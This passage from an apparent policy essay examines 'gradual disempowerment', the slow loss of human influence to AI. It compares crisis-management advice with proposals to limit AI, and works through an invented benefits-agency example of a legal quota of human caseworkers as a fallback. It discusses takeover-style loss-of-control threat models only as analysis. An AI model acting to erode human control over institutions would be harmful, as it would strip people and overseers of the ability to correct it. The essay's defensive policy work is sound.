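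- **Limiting AI's influence.** Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. Social norms could also discourage AI that is too autonomous.
- **Strengthening people's influence.** This includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules that keep law and science understandable to people, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests.
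- **Aligning whole systems.** Researchers would study how a civilisation made up of people, institutions and AI systems could go on serving people. The paper admits that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

The two lists overlap only in part.

| Crisis researchers' advice | Nearest intervention | Does it fit gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for signals | Measuring influence | Yes, if the team follows trends as well as incidents |
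| Examine what society depends on | Measuring influence, limiting AI | Yes, but it covers only half of the problem |
| Treat interventions as experiments | Measuring whether interventions work | Yes, for small and reversible measures |
| Avoid a false sense of closure | None | Yes, after an incident |
| Hold attention and be transparent | Limiting AI, through social norms | Partly, since attention may go to another danger |
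| Obtain powers for quick and massive intervention | Limiting AI | Poorly, since it may weaken people's influence on the state |
| None | Strengthening people's influence | Missing from the advice |
| None | Aligning whole systems | Missing from the advice |

The advice to examine dependence comes closest to fitting, but crisis researchers ask only whether people depend on the source of the threat, as poor patients depend on cheap antibiotics. Kulveit and colleagues are just as concerned with whether institutions still depend on people. Buying from five AI companies instead of one would reduce a society's reliance on any single company, but it would not make the government more dependent on its citizens.

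Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell whether an intervention works, and experiments would help answer that. For example, a government could keep more human staff in some tax offices than in others and compare how many errors each group corrected. But an experiment in a few offices cannot show effects that appear only when a whole economy changes, such as competitors undercutting firms that keep human workers. Those effects are central to the argument for gradual disempowerment.

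The two lists conflict over emergency powers. Boin and colleagues want elected institutions to control such powers, and they worry about damage to democratic checks. In a flood or a pandemic, citizens temporarily give up some influence over the state to save lives, but in gradual disempowerment that influence is what needs protecting, and the state may be handing its own work to AI. Emergency powers would also be of little use without people to replace the AI systems. A minister with the legal right to switch off every AI system in the welfare service would not use it if payments would stop the next morning.

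Most of what the label leaves out concerns citizens. Its advice is for leaders, and it assumes that a government wants to protect the public and needs only better warning, more support and stronger powers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep this motive if they no longer needed people, so they look for ways in which people could go on influencing them. One proposal is an AI delegate, which might help someone who cannot follow a fast negotiation, but that person would gain influence only if they could tell whether the delegate was representing them faithfully. Another is aligning whole systems, which is still a research programme and has not yet produced anything a minister could adopt.

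### Acting too early or too late

A government that takes drastic measures against an uncertain threat can lose the public's trust. The measures look foolish if the threat fades, and Boin and colleagues warn that even a government whose measures prevent the damage may be accused of having cried wolf. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *How COVID-19 exposes the vulnerability of public leaders* reports that leaders who wait must answer the charge of "too little, too late". During the second wave in autumn 2020, the Dutch cabinet imposed a partial lockdown only when infections were out of control, and by October neighbouring countries had blacklisted the Netherlands.

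A government that responds too late to a pandemic learns of its mistake within weeks, but one that let people lose influence to AI might not find out for decades. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that human control of armed forces could slip away in steps too small for anyone to notice until people had already given up their authority. They suggest studies that follow the same organisations over a long period, which might reveal the decline before its worst effects.

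Early action on AI could also help cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent, a risk that early action on a virus does not carry. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills that they believe AI will replace. If a government declared that humanity was about to lose control of the economy to AI, some students would decide that there was no point in training as accountants, and some firms would stop teaching beginners. Nobody seems to have tested how such announcements affect people's choices, but the possibility counts against declaring a crisis on weak evidence.

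The dilemma is much less severe for some measures than for others. A ban on automating office work would be expensive, and if the threat proved imaginary, voters would have good reason to resent it. Monitoring costs little by comparison. Keeping enough trained people to run a public service without AI costs more, but it is also useful in a cyberattack or a power cut, whether or not the AI threat is real. Boin and colleagues note that specific capacities like these are easier to build when a threat is slow and well known.

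### Preparing for a crisis that may not come

Another way out of the dilemma is to prepare now and act when a crisis has changed people's minds. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended this for international AI rules in a March 2026 paper for Chatham House. They think binding global agreement is nearly impossible in normal conditions, but that a shock, such as a series of AI failures that froze financial markets, could make inaction worse than agreement. They do not want such a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

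They draw their lessons from three earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to lasting rules on how much capital banks must hold. Banks had failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 killed millions of people but led to almost no lasting international system, because governments disputed the origin of the virus, blamed one another and faced a public that distrusted experts.

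Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny the problem, the harm falls equally on all major powers, the sector has experts whose authority people accept, and existing bodies can coordinate a response. Gradual disempowerment fits all four conditions poorly. Its harm is easy to deny, and the countries that automate fastest might gain an advantage from it. No profession has accepted authority on how much influence people should keep. The problem affects every sector, so no existing body could coordinate the response. In these respects it resembles climate change, which the paper cites as a crisis that has so far produced only inadequate commitments.

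A shock that met the conditions would probably be something other than gradual loss of control, such as a market crash or an attack on power grids, and the rules that followed would deal with that shock. Those rules might even reduce most people's influence. Wilkinson and colleagues want technical bodies such as national AI safety institutes to hold formal authority in a crisis, with judicial and public scrutiny. They acknowledge that after the 2008 crisis, poorer countries had little say over financial rules they had to accept.

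If no crisis comes, many of the proposed preparations would go unused, including emergency hotlines between governments, international teams of technical experts and protocols for shutting models down. Others would still be useful, such as having outsiders use AI systems' public interfaces to monitor their behavior, much as financial regulators watch markets, until companies accept closer inspection. Drafting treaties in advance, as the paper advises, may also be useful without a crisis. Its example is an amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led the drafting years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016, and no disaster forced them to. But it helped that chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and no comparable product would make it profitable to delegate less to AI.

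Of the paper's ideas, automatic triggers suit gradual disempowerment best. Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to define in advance the conditions that activate their contingency powers. They also describe how regulators have scored the world's most important banks since the financial crisis. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital, even if it is not in trouble. A government could attach a similar trigger to its dependence on AI.

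### An invented example of a limit set in advance

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a month. It keeps 200 caseworkers, each of whom can decide 100 claims a month without AI. Together they could decide 20,000, so the agency's human fallback covers 20 per cent of its work. All the figures in this example are invented.

If the government waits for an incident, no one cares about the fallback while the AI works, and managers who need to save money can let it shrink to 10 per cent, and later to 2 per cent. If the AI wrongly rejects a few thousand claims and the newspapers find out, the agency can pay the claimants, the supplier can correct the software, and the minister can announce that the problem is solved without anyone discussing the number of caseworkers.

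Suppose a law requires the fallback to cover at least 30 per cent of claims. The agency would need 300 caseworkers to decide 30,000 claims a month, 100 more than it has. The rule applies even if nothing has gone wrong. An inspector needs to know only how many claims arrive and how many people can decide them, not whether the AI is safe or whether human influence is declining in general. The required number of caseworkers also grows with the number of claims. If claims rose to 150,000 a month, 300 caseworkers would cover only 20 per cent, and the agency would need 450.

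In the first month of a breakdown, the rule would modestly reduce the number of undecided claims, from 80,000 to 70,000. It matters more if the government wants to stop using the AI permanently, perhaps because a court has found it unfair. The agency would then need 1,000 caseworkers. If each caseworker can train one newcomer every six months while still deciding claims, the number of caseworkers would double twice a year.

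| Caseworkers when the AI stops | Fallback | Time until the agency has 1,000 | Undecided claims by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 3 years | About 2.8 million |
| 200 | 20% | 18 months | 960,000 |
| 300 | 30% | 1 year | 660,000 |

An agency with 300 caseworkers could abandon the AI, though it would be painful. With 20, hardly any minister would attempt it, and the supplier would know that. With none, the agency would have nobody to train new caseworkers.

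If a caseworker costs 60,000 euros a year, the extra 100 cost 6 million, or 5 euros for each of the 1.2 million claims the agency decides each year. Voters could discuss whether human control of the agency is worth that price. The questions about human control in the 2026 polls did not mention a price.

The agency could technically meet such a rule by employing 300 people who approve whatever the AI recommends, but they would soon lose the ability to decide claims themselves. To prevent this, the law could require them to decide 30,000 randomly chosen claims each month without first seeing the AI's answers, and require the agency to work without the AI for a few days each year. Comparing the staff's decisions with the AI's would also audit the AI.

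If the AI is more accurate than the caseworkers, the rule gives 30,000 claimants a month a worse decision. The agency could reduce this harm by having a second caseworker review every claim on which the first caseworker and the AI disagree, though this would take more staff. If caseworkers kept doing worse than the AI, parliament would have evidence for lowering the limit and could do so openly. The 30 per cent figure is also arbitrary, because nobody knows the level below which recovery fails. But a limit that parliament can revise still slows the decline. With no limit, an agency can lose its fallback without anyone deciding that it should.

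A fallback preserves the ability to do without AI, but it does not make a government listen to its citizens or give people wages in an economy that no longer needs their work. A fallback is also easier to require of a benefits agency, which has no competitors, than of an insurance company, which would lose customers to cheaper rivals unless the rule applied to them too. Competition is strongest between armies, because a commander who keeps people in charge may fear losing to one who does not.

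Fujimoto and Benz suggest a way around this. Rival states could each insist that the other keep people in control of its forces, because both would be in more danger from fully autonomous weapons than from the other side's officers. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. He went against procedure and judged the report a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. The United States had good reason to want a person in his job. Compliance would be hard to verify, though. An inspector can count and test caseworkers, but no army is likely to let a rival check whether its officers still make the decisions.
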